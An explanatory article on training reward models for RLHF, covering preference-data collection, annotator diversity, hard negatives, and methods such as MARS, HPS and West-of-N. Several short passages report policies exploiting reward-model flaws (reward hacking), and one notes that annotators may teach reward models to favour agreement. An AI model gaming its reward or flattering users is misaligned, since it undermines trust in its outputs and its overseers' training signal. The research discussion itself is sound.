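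Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time because A is shorter. They prefer B to C 90% of the time because C's mistake stands out next to B, a similar answer without the mistake. The mistake is harder to notice next to A, so people prefer A to C only 60% of the time. No set of Bradley-Terry scores fits all three figures, because scores that matched the first two would predict that A beats C about 93% of the time.

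Training therefore finds a compromise that depends on which pairs are common. If the policy writes A, B and C with probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, most comparisons between different answers are between A and B, and the best fit scores A about 0.25 above B. If the probabilities are 10%, 10% and 80%, most comparisons involve C, and the best fit scores B about 1.2 above A. The annotators and answers are the same in both cases, but the two reward models would train the policy in opposite directions.

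A reward model fitted to responses from an early policy that often makes mistakes may rank good answers differently from one fitted to a later policy's responses. This can happen because one score per response rarely explains everyone's choices. If it did, both reward models would rank the answers the same way, provided that each policy sometimes wrote every response and the data were unlimited.

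Munos and colleagues propose a preference model that reads both responses and predicts which one people would choose. Such a model can learn all three percentages, and how often each pair occurs affects it much less. The generative reward models in NVIDIA's recent work also read two responses at once. However, the policy's reward then depends on which response its own is compared with. Responses B and C each win 40% of the time against A, so the reward doesn't discourage the mistake, but C wins only 10% of the time against B. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* compares every policy response with a fixed response from Google's Gemma 4 31B, while NVIDIA's previous method compared the policy's responses with one another.

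### Collecting in rounds

Developers who want on-policy data have to keep collecting it. They train a policy, sample new responses from it, have people label them, retrain the reward model and start again. Meta went through 14 such rounds for Llama 2 in 2023.

Lambert writes that when a company buys labels, a smaller contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with a new batch of data each week. The buyer and the annotators spend the first weeks refining the instructions, and the buyer usually throws away more of those early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

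Data collection often doesn't go to plan. Data companies schedule their annotators weeks ahead, so a team whose model isn't ready can't always postpone. It may then pay for comparisons between responses from a model it already knows it will replace. Lambert thinks developers probably never use millions of dollars' worth of such data in their final models.

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) used a more targeted version of the cycle. After each round of RLHF, the team tested the policy on its own chat benchmarks and assembled data to address the weaknesses it found. The team also reports that larger policies are more likely to exploit flaws in the reward model, especially a smaller one. In response, it trained a larger reward model on more data and made it follow written principles, so that the team could change what it rewarded between rounds without retraining it.

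ActiveUltraFeedback also works in repeated batches, but it uses each batch to retrain the model that predicts quality, then chooses the next pairs based on the new predictions. It can therefore concentrate on the most useful comparisons in the pool. However, the same 30 models write the responses throughout, so the method won't find mistakes that only the new policy makes.

### Annotators with different preferences

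PRISM was the main attempt to record how preferences differ among people. Its 1,500 annotators discussed their values with chatbots, and their first prompts went to models drawn from a pool of 21. In later turns, all the candidate responses came from the model whose response the annotator had preferred in the first turn, so they varied less.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the candidate responses must vary as well as the annotators. Suppose someone tells a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If all four candidate responses are secular, both groups have to choose among those, and the data will not show that they disagree. In the linear model, none of the pairs differ in the relevant direction.

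To find out how common this is, they surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts with four responses and picked a favourite. For most prompts, the team had written or selected responses at opposite ends of one of two scales from research on world values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from economic and physical security to self-expression. People's choices varied widely within every country.

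In English, all 21 models' answers to the same prompts leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, but only 41% of the participants' own scores fell in that region. Drawing several responses from a model added little variety. A set of four contained at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time on average, and at least one that emphasised security 30% of the time.

One proposed remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of response makes similar ones less likely. In practice, a single model is prompted to write four responses together that "represent diverse values". The prompt doesn't name the values, yet the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%, and the share with a security-minded answer to 53%. The models could write such answers but rarely did so by default.

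To test whether the wider choice of responses helped training, they then compared three sets of responses to PRISM's prompts: ordinary samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and negatively correlated responses from the same Llama model. GPT-4o chose the response closer to a given value, and the team trained policies on those choices. Policies trained on either of the first two sets beat the original model on that value only about half the time, which is close to chance. Policies trained on the negatively correlated responses won about 70–90% of comparisons.

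One model with a better prompt was therefore more useful than 21 models without it. GPT-4o both labelled the data and graded the policies. It sometimes misjudged the values, but it did so under all three conditions. A more important limit is that the experiments trained policies and did not measure a reward model's accuracy. The same reasoning should apply to a reward model, but the benefit could be larger or smaller.

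Negatively correlated responses also differ from on-policy data, even when the policy generates them, because it would seldom write them without the special instruction. In the first turn of each conversation, Community Alignment combines three responses from the new method with one ordinary Llama response. The table compares Community Alignment with the two older datasets, using Zhang and colleagues' figures.

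| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Median comparisons per annotator | unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | at least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

When ten people answer the same prompt, researchers can see disagreement directly, whereas HelpSteer3's filtering would remove much of it. Many answers from each person help show whether the disagreement is random or reflects stable differences. Annotators explained their choice in writing in 44% of comparisons, which can reveal whether a response won for its values, its length or something else.

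Annotators wrote many of the prompts themselves, which makes the conversations more natural. But Lambert mentions a question inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the answers. People may prefer responses that agree with what they have just said, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to reward agreement.

### What developers disclose

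Large-scale collection of human preferences remains one of the least documented parts of RLHF. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with both all of its human preference data and a description of how its developer collected it. The HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preferences that developers have used in their models. For the leading commercial models, outsiders don't even know the proportion of human to AI labels.

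Cost and contracts both contribute to this. Data companies' standard terms often forbid buyers from publishing the data they buy. Lambert says that many newer teams use AI labels or existing reward models instead of human data. Companies can also collect choices from their own users by showing them two answers side by side. Some train on those choices, while others use them only to compare models.

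NVIDIA publishes more about its preference data than most developers. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* reuses the human preference data of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, which comes from two public collections, HelpSteer3 and votes from the chatbot comparison site Arena. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists both sources and "some more recently collected human preference data", but doesn't describe that newer data's prompts, annotators or size.

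## What is a hard negative?

A hard negative is a rejected response that is clearly worse than the chosen one on careful inspection, but that the current reward model scores nearly as high or higher. In the correctness-and-length example, the correct answer in every ordinary pair is also the longer one, so a reward model trained only on those pairs gives a short correct answer and a long wrong one the same score. The long wrong answer is a hard negative for that model. The term "hard negative" is older than RLHF, and researchers have used it in slightly different ways.

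### From face detection to text retrieval

The idea of a hard negative comes from programs that find objects in images. Sung and Poggio's *Example-based Learning for View-based Human Face Detection* (1994) describes a detector that divides an image into small overlapping windows and classifies each as a face or not. Almost every window in a photograph is background, and most background looks nothing like a face. Sung and Poggio noted that training the detector further on the windows it misclassified could correct its errors.

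*Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining* (Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick, 2016) describes the usual procedure. The developer trains a detector on all the labelled objects and a small random sample of background, then runs it on more images. Wherever the detector reports an object that isn't there, the developer adds that piece of background to the training set and trains again. Researchers first called this bootstrapping and later hard negative mining. The method made better use of data in which background examples could outnumber objects by 100,000 to one. At every training step, the paper's own version computes the loss on about 4,000 regions from two images, removes near-duplicates and trains on the 128 regions with the highest loss.

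Contrastive learning applied the idea to data without labels. It trains a model to give similar items similar embeddings by comparing an item (the anchor) with one that should be close to it and others (the negatives) that should be far away. *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples* (Robinson, Chuang et al., 2020) sets two requirements for negatives. They should be of a different kind from the anchor, and the model should currently place them close to it. To meet the second requirement, the method weights an item's probability of being sampled by e^(β·s), where s is its similarity to the anchor. With β = 5, an item with a similarity of 0.8 is about 20 times as likely to be sampled as an equally common item with a similarity of 0.2.

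The two requirements conflict. If the anchor is a photograph of an oak, the closest candidate negative may well be another oak. Robinson and colleagues correct for this only approximately, so raising β gives harder negatives but also makes the remaining false negatives more harmful.

Text retrieval has the same problem. A search model learns from a question, a passage that answers it and passages that don't. According to *Towards Robust Ranker for Text Retrieval* (2022), models trained only on random negatives performed much worse, so developers commonly used BM25, a keyword search method, to find passages that share words with the question. But the best matches may be correct answers that nobody has labelled. *ItColBERT* (2026), a paper on an Italian search model, therefore discards the top five results for each question and samples negatives from the rest.

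### Near misses and overrated responses

Some researchers call a rejected response hard when it closely resembles the chosen one. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026) builds a benchmark partly from such near misses. It takes a high-scoring record of an AI agent completing a task and makes small changes to the agent's visible text, such as replacing a current constraint with an outdated one. The tool calls stay the same, so a reward model can't reject the altered version for its length or formatting.

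Other papers call a response hard when the current model scores it too high. *MagicSelector* (2026) trains a model to choose software tools for a request. The current model scores all the candidate tools, and the highest-scoring wrong ones become the hard negatives for the next round of training. *Hard Negative Sampling via Large Language Models for Recommendation* (2025) applies the same test to product recommendations.

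Being a near miss and being overrated are separate properties, and a rejected response can have either one without the other. Suppose the chosen response gives the boiling point of water at sea level as 100°C, and the rejected response is identical except that it gives 10°C. The texts differ by one character, but a reward model that has learned the fact may score the chosen response 5 points higher. Now suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, the chosen response is "Canberra", and the rejected response is three confident paragraphs about Sydney. The responses have little text in common, but a reward model that favours longer responses may score the Sydney answer 2 points higher.

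Resemblance can also mean similar quality. *HPS* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes hard responses as closely resembling the preferred one, but measures resemblance by reward. It samples 100 responses to each prompt and scores them with an existing reward model, which stands in for people's true preferences. If that model is accurate, the hardest rejected response is the second-best one, which may be only slightly worse than the best. The Sydney answer would rank near the bottom, although it would be the most useful for training the length-favouring reward model.

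### How the margin affects learning

A pair's effect on training depends on its margin, m. The Bradley-Terry loss is

loss = −log σ(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)),

and its derivative with respect to the margin is

−e^(−m) / (1 + e^(−m)) = −σ(−m).

The gradient is negative, so raising the margin lowers the loss. Its size, σ(−m), is the model's predicted probability that the annotator would prefer the response they rejected.

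| Margin | Loss | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

If all 64 pairs in a batch have a margin of 4, their gradients add up to only about 1.15, not much more than the gradient from a single pair with a margin of −2. If one of the 64 has a margin of −2, it supplies about 44% of the total. A batch of easy pairs takes as much computation as any other, but the reward model learns almost nothing from it. Some optimisers rescale small gradients, so the model's weights may still change, but mostly to widen margins that are already large.

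The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is −σ(−m) multiplied by the gradient of the margin, which in the linear model is the feature difference d. The reward model trained on ordinary pairs ended with weights of about 0.75 for correctness and 0.75 for length. For another ordinary pair, d = (1, 1), the margin is 1.5 and the gradient size is 0.18 for each weight. For a short correct answer against a long wrong one, d = (1, −1), the margin is 0 and the gradient size is 0.50 for each weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step on this second pair changes the weights to (0.80, 0.70). The step is nearly three times as large as one on the ordinary pair, and it raises the weight on correctness while lowering the weight on length.

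A near miss may affect training less than its margin suggests. If a wrong sign in a proof barely changes the reward model's features, the feature difference d is close to zero, and training on the pair has little effect until the model develops features that distinguish the two proofs.

The gradient also differs from the information formula used to choose pairs before labelling. That formula's factor, p(1 − p), is about 0.1 at margins of both 2 and −2, because the model is equally confident at both. Once an annotator has chosen, the two cases differ, because a margin of −2 means the model gave that choice a probability of only 12%. The model may be wrong about the responses, or the label may be a poor guide to their quality.

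*LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) gives some evidence that harder pairs help when the labels are reliable. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model on school maths problems, using the correct solution as the chosen response, and harder rejected responses consistently led to better results. Maths problems have known answers, so the labels were less doubtful than they would be for advice or poetry. The model was a policy trained with DPO, not a reward model, but DPO's loss has the same form as the standard reward-model loss.

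### Why the margin cannot identify a hard negative

A small or negative margin can also come from an ambiguous pair, where careful judges disagree or see no real difference. Or the pair may contain a false negative, a rejected response that is at least as good as the chosen one. (In object detection, "false negative" means an object that the detector missed.) The table gives four cases with invented margins.

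| Chosen response | Rejected response | Margin | What the pair contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct proof | The same proof with one wrong sign | 0.1 | A hard negative |
| A short true answer | A long, confident false one | −2 | A hard negative |
| A good poem | An equally good poem | 0.1 | No clear difference: an ambiguous pair |
| A wrong answer | A correct answer, labelled rejected by mistake | −2 | A false negative |

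The proof and the poem have the same margin, so their gradients with respect to the margin are the same size. Someone can check the proof and show that its conclusion no longer follows. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) creates errors of this kind by reversing signs or swapping operators when a model keeps solving easy problems correctly. But if the wrong sign is an obvious misprint and the next line is right, judges may disagree about whether it matters, and the pair becomes ambiguous.

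A response can be wrong without containing a false statement. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that score each step of a solution, presents a later step from the same solution as the next one. The step may be correct, but it comes too early to follow from the work so far. A reward model that checks only whether the step is true would score it too high.

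For the poems, a margin near zero is the right answer. If a share q of annotators prefer the first poem, their choices change the margin at an average rate proportional to

q·σ(−m) − (1 − q)·σ(m) = q − σ(m).

When annotators are evenly split, this is zero at m = 0. But if the dataset records only one annotator's choice, the pair pushes the margin towards that choice with a strength of about 0.5. For instance, if the poem that happened to win has rhymes, the reward model may learn to favour rhyme.

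The gradient from the mislabelled answer pushes the model to score a correct answer lower. The problem grows as the reward model improves. Suppose it scores the better response 4 points higher in each of 1,000 pairs, but 50 pairs have reversed labels. The 950 correctly labelled pairs have a margin of 4, and their gradients total about 17. The 50 mislabelled pairs have a margin of −4, and their gradients total about 49. A developer who kept only the pairs with negative margins would keep only the 50 mislabelled pairs.

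An adversarial example is an input that a person or an algorithm has constructed to make a model fail. The term describes how a response was made, whereas "hard negative" describes its quality and score. If the long false answer is an ordinary sample from a language model, it is a hard negative but not an adversarial example. If someone wrote it to exploit the reward model's bias toward length, it is both. A correct answer that someone reworded until the reward model scored it too low would be an adversarial example but not a hard negative, because the response is still good.

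Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the reward model. This means checking the answers for the proof and the two factual questions, and asking several people about the poems. *MagicSelector* can safely choose the highest-scoring wrong tools only because it first removes every tool listed as correct, but preference data rarely include a complete list of good responses. *Hard Negative Sample-Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (2025) uses a separate verifier to check for specific faults in maths solutions, such as missing steps or misused symbols. It selects solutions in which the model has high confidence but the verifier finds serious problems.

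Baldo and colleagues use a similar test when looking for reward hacking. They show a language model groups of responses labelled by whether the reward model scored them higher or lower. They ask it to list flaws that appear in the higher-scoring responses and make them worse for the reader, leaving out real quality and neutral differences in style. The language model can return an empty list, since a high score may be deserved. The test can still make mistakes because it relies on the language model's judgement.

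### Hardness changes during training

A response is hard only for a particular model at a particular time. If training raises a pair's margin from −2 to 4, the size of its gradient falls from 0.88 to 0.02, although the responses and the label haven't changed. As the gradient shrinks, the margin rises more slowly. With small steps on a single pair in the linear model, raising the margin from 0 to 2 takes about three times as much training as raising it from −2 to 0, and raising it from 2 to 4 takes about 17 times as much as raising it from −2 to 0.

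*Conan-Embedding-v2* (2025) trains a model to compare texts and replaces negatives as they become easy. It scores each negative at the start and again during training, and replaces it once the score has fallen by more than about a sixth and is below 0.7 in absolute value. A negative that started at 0.80 would be replaced when its score fell below about 0.67. The paper also notes that negatives that are hard for one model may not be hard for another. Hard negatives chosen with an older reward model may therefore include many pairs that are easy for a newer one.

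Hardness is not very informative at the start of training, because a new reward model's scoring layer has learned nothing about preferences. If the model's scores all begin near zero, every pair has a margin near zero and a gradient of about 0.5. *MagicSelector* therefore trains its first model on random negatives and uses that model's mistakes in the next round.

Even negatives that are hard for the current model may add little if they all come from the same kind of data. *ItColBERT* searched its model's own results on 50,000 questions for negatives, then retrained the model with them. The questions and passages all came from a single collection, the one on which the model was already strongest. At the first check, scores barely changed on three benchmarks and fell on a test of long documents, though that test had only 200 questions, so the fall could have been chance. The paper kept the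 earlier model and concluded that a useful search would need to draw on encyclopedia-style text and long documents instead. The experiment involved a search model, but the same limit probably applies to reward models.

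## How are hard negatives found among sampled responses?

To find hard negatives, developers sample many responses to a prompt and look for bad ones that the current reward model scores highly. The procedure resembles the one for object detectors, except that the developer needs a trusted label to tell whether a high-scoring response is really worse. It has five steps:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, usually from the policy.
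2. Score them with the current reward model.
3. Obtain a trusted label for each response, or only for the high-scoring ones if labels are expensive.
4. Pair each high-scoring wrong response with a good response to the same prompt.
5. Retrain the reward model on these pairs along with ordinary ones, then sample again.

The third step usually takes the most effort. In mathematics, a program can easily compare a final answer with the known one, but for advice or fiction, people or a stronger model must provide the label. Wrong labels are especially harmful here because the search favours pairs where the reward model's ranking differs from the label.

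### One problem and eight solutions

Suppose a policy writes eight solutions to this problem: "A shop raises the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now?" The correct answer is £80, because the rise takes the price to £100 and the cut then takes off £20. The reward model gives the eight solutions these invented scores.

| Solution | Final answer | Score |
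|---|---|---|
| A: adds the percentages to get a 5% rise, in neat numbered steps | £84 | 2.4 |
| B: correct, with full working | £80 | 2.1 |
| C: claims that a rise followed by a cut always cancels out | £80 | 1.7 |
| D: correct, in one line | £80 | 1.3 |
| E: reaches £100, then cuts 10% instead of 20% | £90 | 0.9 |
| F: forgets the cut | £100 | 0.2 |
| G: adds £25 and subtracts £20 | £85 | −0.6 |
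| H: restates the problem and stops | none | −2.0 |

A program that checks final answers accepts B, C and D. Mining picks A, the highest-scoring wrong solution, and pairs it with a correct one such as B. The next table compares this pair with pairs other rules might produce.

| How the pair is chosen | Chosen | Rejected | Margin | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mining | B | A | −0.3 | 0.57 |
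| One random draw | B | F | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Best correct against worst wrong | B | H | 4.1 | 0.02 |
| Highest against lowest score, with no outside label | A | H | 4.4 | 0.01 |

Eight solutions make 28 pairs, but in 13 of them both solutions are right or both are wrong, so checking the answers doesn't show which is better. The other 15 pairs have an average gradient size of about 0.26. Only three of them include A, so a developer who picks pairs at random will usually miss the reward model's worst mistake on this problem.

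The mined pair also trains the reward model on a more specific difference. A and B both show their working, so the model has to distinguish them by their mathematics. B and H differ in almost everything, including length, and the model already ranks them correctly. The pair in the last row is worse because it uses A as the chosen response. A is probably better than H, so the label is defensible, but training on this pair slightly raises A's score when it should fall.

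Checking only the final answer misses the error in Solution C. Its rule is false, since a 25% rise followed by a 25% cut would leave the coat at £75. If the developer pairs C with A, the reward model learns to prefer one false rule to another.

After retraining, A may score well below B. The next round might reveal a different mistake, or the same mistake in different words.

### Convincing wrong answers in mathematics

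*Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), from OpenAI, is the best-known early use of this search in mathematics. Its reward model judged each step of a solution. The team chose convincing wrong answers for labelling, meaning solutions that the current reward model rated highly but whose final answer was wrong. The paper reported that labels chosen this way were more useful than the same number spread evenly over sampled solutions.

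The answer check found the candidates, and people then judged every step. Checking each step catches mistakes like the one in solution C, but *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) notes that it took a lot of labour. The paper estimates that step labels gave an improvement of about 8% over outcome labels alone.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* also compared the kinds of label directly, using a large step-level reward model instead of people to reduce the cost. The team sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem and trained small reward models on three kinds of label: the large model's judgment of each step, its judgment of the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. Step labels worked best regardless of how many solutions were sampled per problem. The large model's whole-solution labels worked better than the answer check because the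 model could reject solutions that reached the right answer by bad reasoning. This comparison isolates the effect of the labels and doesn't measure the effect of searching for convincing wrong answers.

Most later work tries to avoid paying people to check steps. One common method is to continue a solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the right answer. If most continuations of solution A's "5% rise" end in £84, that step is probably wrong. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) argues that these labels are indirect and give little control over the type or position of the errors. It adds that, on recent benchmarks, reward models are still poor at locating the first mistake in a solution.

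The labels are even less certain for AI agents, whose individual actions often can't be called right or wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that developers estimate an action's value from how the task turns out, while some newer work on reasoning gets step labels from formal verification tools. It adds that a step-level reward model is still learned, so a policy can exploit it.

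### Disagreement among reward models

When answers can't be checked, a developer may want to choose which pairs are worth paying to label. One old method is to train several reward models and choose pairs on which they disagree. Christiano, Leike and colleagues used it in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), where people compared short clips of simulated robots and video games.

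Suppose three reward models give one response in a pair a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, while for another pair all three give 50%. The average is 50% for both pairs, but the models' predictions differ only on the first, so a label for that pair would show which model is closer to the truth. The second pair may just be ambiguous.

Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD) measures this disagreement as the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions. Entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, so a 50% prediction has 1 bit and a 90% or 10% prediction has about 0.47 bits. For the first pair, the average prediction has 1 bit of entropy and the separate predictions average about 0.65 bits, which gives a score of about 0.35 bits. The second pair scores zero.

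Disagreement among the models is a poor way to find mistakes they all share. If every model learned from data in which neat numbered steps appeared with correct answers, all of them may score solution A above solution B. If they do, their predictions will agree, and the developer won't ask for a label.

Melikidze and colleagues tested a related rule called InfoMax in their comparison of ways to choose pairs. They put several small networks on top of one frozen language model and used the spread of the networks' scores to measure uncertainty. From this they calculated the highest and lowest plausible probability that the first response in each pair wins. InfoMax picks the pair with the widest gap between the two. If both responses have a predicted score of 1.0, give or take 1, the probability could be from 12% to 88%. If the scores are 1.0, give or take 0.1, it lies between 45% and 55%, so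 InfoMax would pass over the pair even though the predicted scores are still equal.

InfoMax pairs raised the reward model's RewardBench 2 score by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs. The difference is slightly below the 0.02 that the study treats as meaningful. Policies trained on InfoMax pairs gained 0.016, compared with 0.046 for random pairs. The prompts, the pool of 30 models and the judge stayed the same, so the experiment isolates the selection rule. The judge evaluated only two responses per prompt, but the team had to generate all 30 first.

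Melikidze and colleagues think DeltaUCB did better because pairs of answers with a large gap in quality get less noisy labels than pairs of similar quality. They also take the strong results from random pairs as a sign that variety matters more for a reward model than large differences in quality.

Active selection saved fewer labels for reward models than for policies. With the best selection rules, policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs beat those trained on 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on the full dataset without active selection.

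All those labels came from a language model. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) gives a reason for caution about human labels. It tested disagreement on 12 simulated control tasks, mostly with a program that labelled each pair according to the true reward. In most tasks, the paper's active method learned as well as the alternatives or better. When the team switched to labels from a crowd of people, no method did better with active than with random selection. The methods assumed a single annotator, so inconsistency among people may explain this, but none of them fitted the human choices well.

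### Pairs with nearly equal scores

A simpler rule needs only one reward model and chooses pairs of responses with nearly equal scores. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that these pairs are the most informative to label. It also proves an upper bound on the number of labels its method needs, and this bound depends on how difficult the particular problem is.

The evidence from language models is less favourable to near ties. In the comparison by Shen, Sun and Ton, choosing near ties worked less well than D-optimality, and so did choosing the pairs with the largest predicted difference. In every round they drew 500 prompts with ten responses each, which gave 22,500 possible pairs, and used each rule to pick between 125 and 1,000 of them. D-optimality did best with small batches and frequent retraining.

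This test compared the selection rules fairly because each used the same kind of pool and the same source of labels. Retraining was also fast, because the small reward model needed only a few minutes to learn from 10,000 labels. Retraining a full language model after every few hundred labels would take far longer.

Choosing near ties also misses the reward model's most confident mistakes. If solution A scored 4 points above solution B, the reward model would give A a 98% chance of being preferred, so the pair would be skipped even if B were better. Only a label from outside the reward model could reveal the mistake.

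### MARS

Bhattacharjee, Simeone and Tandon (2026), in *MARS*, apply the idea to pairs that already have labels. They don't search new samples for hard negatives. Instead, they paraphrase the responses in existing pairs and make more paraphrases where the reward model's margin is close to zero. (Skywork-Reward-V2, from 2025, also starts from the reward model's failures, but retrieves other pairs that resemble them.)

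If pair i has margin m_i, its share of the paraphrases is

q_i = e^(−τ|m_i|) / Σ_j e^(−τ|m_j|).

The setting τ controls how strongly the method favours small margins. After each round of training, the developer recalculates the margins and divides a fixed number of new paraphrases among the pairs. If each response in a pair is paraphrased once, the two versions of the chosen response can be matched with the two versions of the rejected one to make four pairs. All four keep the original label, so the method needs no further annotation. However, it relies on the paraphrasing model to preserve whatever made one response better, which is a risk if the difference is a single number or a minus sign.

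The formula uses only the size of the margin, not its sign. A pair with a margin of −5, which the reward model ranks badly wrong, gets the same share as one with a margin of +5. MARS therefore gives larger shares to uncertain pairs and smaller shares to the hard negatives that the reward model misranks most.

The allocation also favors small-margin pairs only weakly at τ = 0.1, the value used in the experiments. A pair with a margin of 5 received 61% as many paraphrases as a pair with a margin of zero. In the coat example, the mined pair would get about one and a half times as many paraphrases as the easy pair of B and H. With τ = 1, it would get about 45 times as many.

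The theory behind MARS concerns the curvature of the loss, which is the information matrix averaged over the pairs. Let c(m) = σ(m)(1 − σ(m)), which is largest when the margin is zero. The theorem assumes that every original pair has a margin of at least a in size and every added pair has one of at most b, where b is smaller than a. It also assumes that the average d dᵀ of the added pairs is at least β times that of the originals in every direction. If a fraction α of all the pairs are originals, the curvature in every direction is then at least

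α + (1 − α) · β · c(b)/c(a)

times what it was before. Bhattacharjee and colleagues admit that the clean split between large and small margins is a simplification.

The assumptions also limit each other. In the linear model, the margin is w·d, so pairs with small margins can't differ much in the direction of the weights w. β is therefore at most (b/a)². With a = 2, b = 0.5 and three added pairs for each original, the expression is at most about 0.35, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement. With a = 5 and b = 2, it can reach about 2.1. The theorem can guarantee a gain in every direction only if a is above about 2.4, which means the reward model already ranks every original pair confidently, whether rightly or wrongly.

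Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small reward model, DeBERTa-v3-base, on 1,000 pairs from each of three datasets, with 2,000 paraphrases per round. MARS had the highest accuracy on all three. They then trained two policies of about one billion parameters with the reward models and used a 3-billion-parameter model to judge the responses.

The most useful comparison is with uniform augmentation because it isolates the decision about where to add paraphrases. Uniform augmentation uses the same paraphrasing model but gives every pair an equal share. The policies trained with MARS won 51–53% of the comparisons in five of six cases and 58% in the other. These win rates have no error ranges, and most are close enough to 50% that chance could explain them. One would also expect a small difference from the mild setting of τ.

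### Hard Preference Sampling

Hard Preference Sampling (HPS) takes its hard rejected responses from new samples and trains the policy on them directly, without fitting a new reward model. The trusted label comes from the existing reward model that Zou and colleagues use to score the 100 responses to each prompt. A rejected response with score s_i receives the weight

q_i = e^(γ·s_i) / Σ_j e^(γ·s_j),

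where the sum covers all the rejected responses to that prompt. Suppose three of them score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. With γ = 5, their weights are about 87%, 12% and 2%. With γ = 0, they are equal, and with γ = −5 the order reverses. To save computation, the method draws a single rejected response using these weights and trains the policy to prefer the best response to it.

Zou and colleagues describe γ as a number above 1, which always favours hard responses. In their experiments, however, they raised γ from −5 to 5 during training, so the policy trained mostly on easy rejected responses at first and on hard ones later.

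Zou and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to compare HPS with ordinary pairwise DPO. On HH-RLHF, HPS raised the average margin from 0.35 to 2.72. This margin is calculated from the policy's own probabilities, which training changes directly, so it is weak evidence that the responses improved. A separate reward model scored the two policies' responses almost the same, at 0.430 for HPS and 0.431 for DPO. When they combined HPS with SPPO, another training method, even the margin hardly changed.

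The benefit was larger with other judges. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the judge, HPS responses won 59% of comparisons on HH-RLHF and DPO responses won 14%, with the rest tied. Twenty people rated answers to 30 prompts and gave HPS an average of 3.93 out of 5, against 3.82 for DPO.

None of these results isolates the effect of hard negatives, because HPS differs from the pairwise baseline in its choice of rejected response, its order of training and its loss. The baseline uses the best and worst responses. A version of HPS with γ fixed at zero would be a better comparison. Training took about the same compute, at 64 GPU-hours for HPS and 63 for the pairwise method, but generating and scoring 100 responses per prompt takes more.

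### West-of-N and the case for easy pairs

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) deliberately choose easy pairs. They train a preference model on human choices, sample 64 responses to each new prompt, and use the model to pick the best as the chosen response and the worst as the rejected one. They then train a new reward model on a mixture of these pairs and the human-labeled pairs.

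No person or outside model checks the new labels, so the method has to choose pairs that the preference model is unlikely to mislabel. Suppose the model's predicted probability is never off by more than ε, and some pair of responses has a clear winner. Pace and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the label on the selected pair is then correct with probability at least 1 − 2ε, which is 80% when ε is 0.1.

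The condition has to hold for every pair, including those the model gets wrong. In the coat example, the reward model gives solution A a 57% chance of beating solution B, when the true figure should be close to zero. ε is therefore at least 0.57, and the guarantee is lost.

Pace and colleagues compared several ways of adding preference pairs to the same human data for the task of summarising Reddit posts. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on held-out human choices and how often the summary it scored highest out of 64 beat one from the starting policy, according to an automatic judge.

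| Training data | Accuracy | Win rate of the top summary |
|---|---|---|
| Human pairs only | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus ordinary self-training | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus best against a random response | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus best against worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Ordinary self-training labels any two sampled responses, including close ones, and it made the reward model slightly worse. Pairing the best response with the worst improved the model on both measures. The two methods differ only in how they form the new pairs, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from more accurate labels and how much from larger differences between responses. The second method reduces annotation, but the developer has to generate 64 responses per prompt and rank them in a tournament.

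The policy wrote all the new responses, which may also have helped. When Pace and colleagues repeated the process with samples from the newly trained policy, accuracy on the old human pairs improved less, but the reward model became better at picking good responses from the policy. These models are old. In the MARS experiments, policies trained with West-of-N reward models lost 52–62% of comparisons to those trained with MARS, but the two methods differed in the source of the responses as well as the difficulty of the pairs.

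West-of-N and hard-negative mining differ mainly in where they get their labels. Pace and colleagues got a further improvement by keeping only the pairs the preference model was most confident about. Earlier research on summaries found that the same kind of filtering made reward models worse when people supplied the labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that close pairs may still be useful if a human labels them, because a human's choice is better evidence of what people prefer than a model's prediction.

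## How are hard negatives written on purpose?

Developers can write the rejected response themselves, or have a language model write it, with a fault they chose in advance. Because they chose the fault, they already know which response to label as rejected. Searching through sampled responses finds only the mistakes that the policy happens to make, and someone still has to decide which of the high-scoring responses are wrong.

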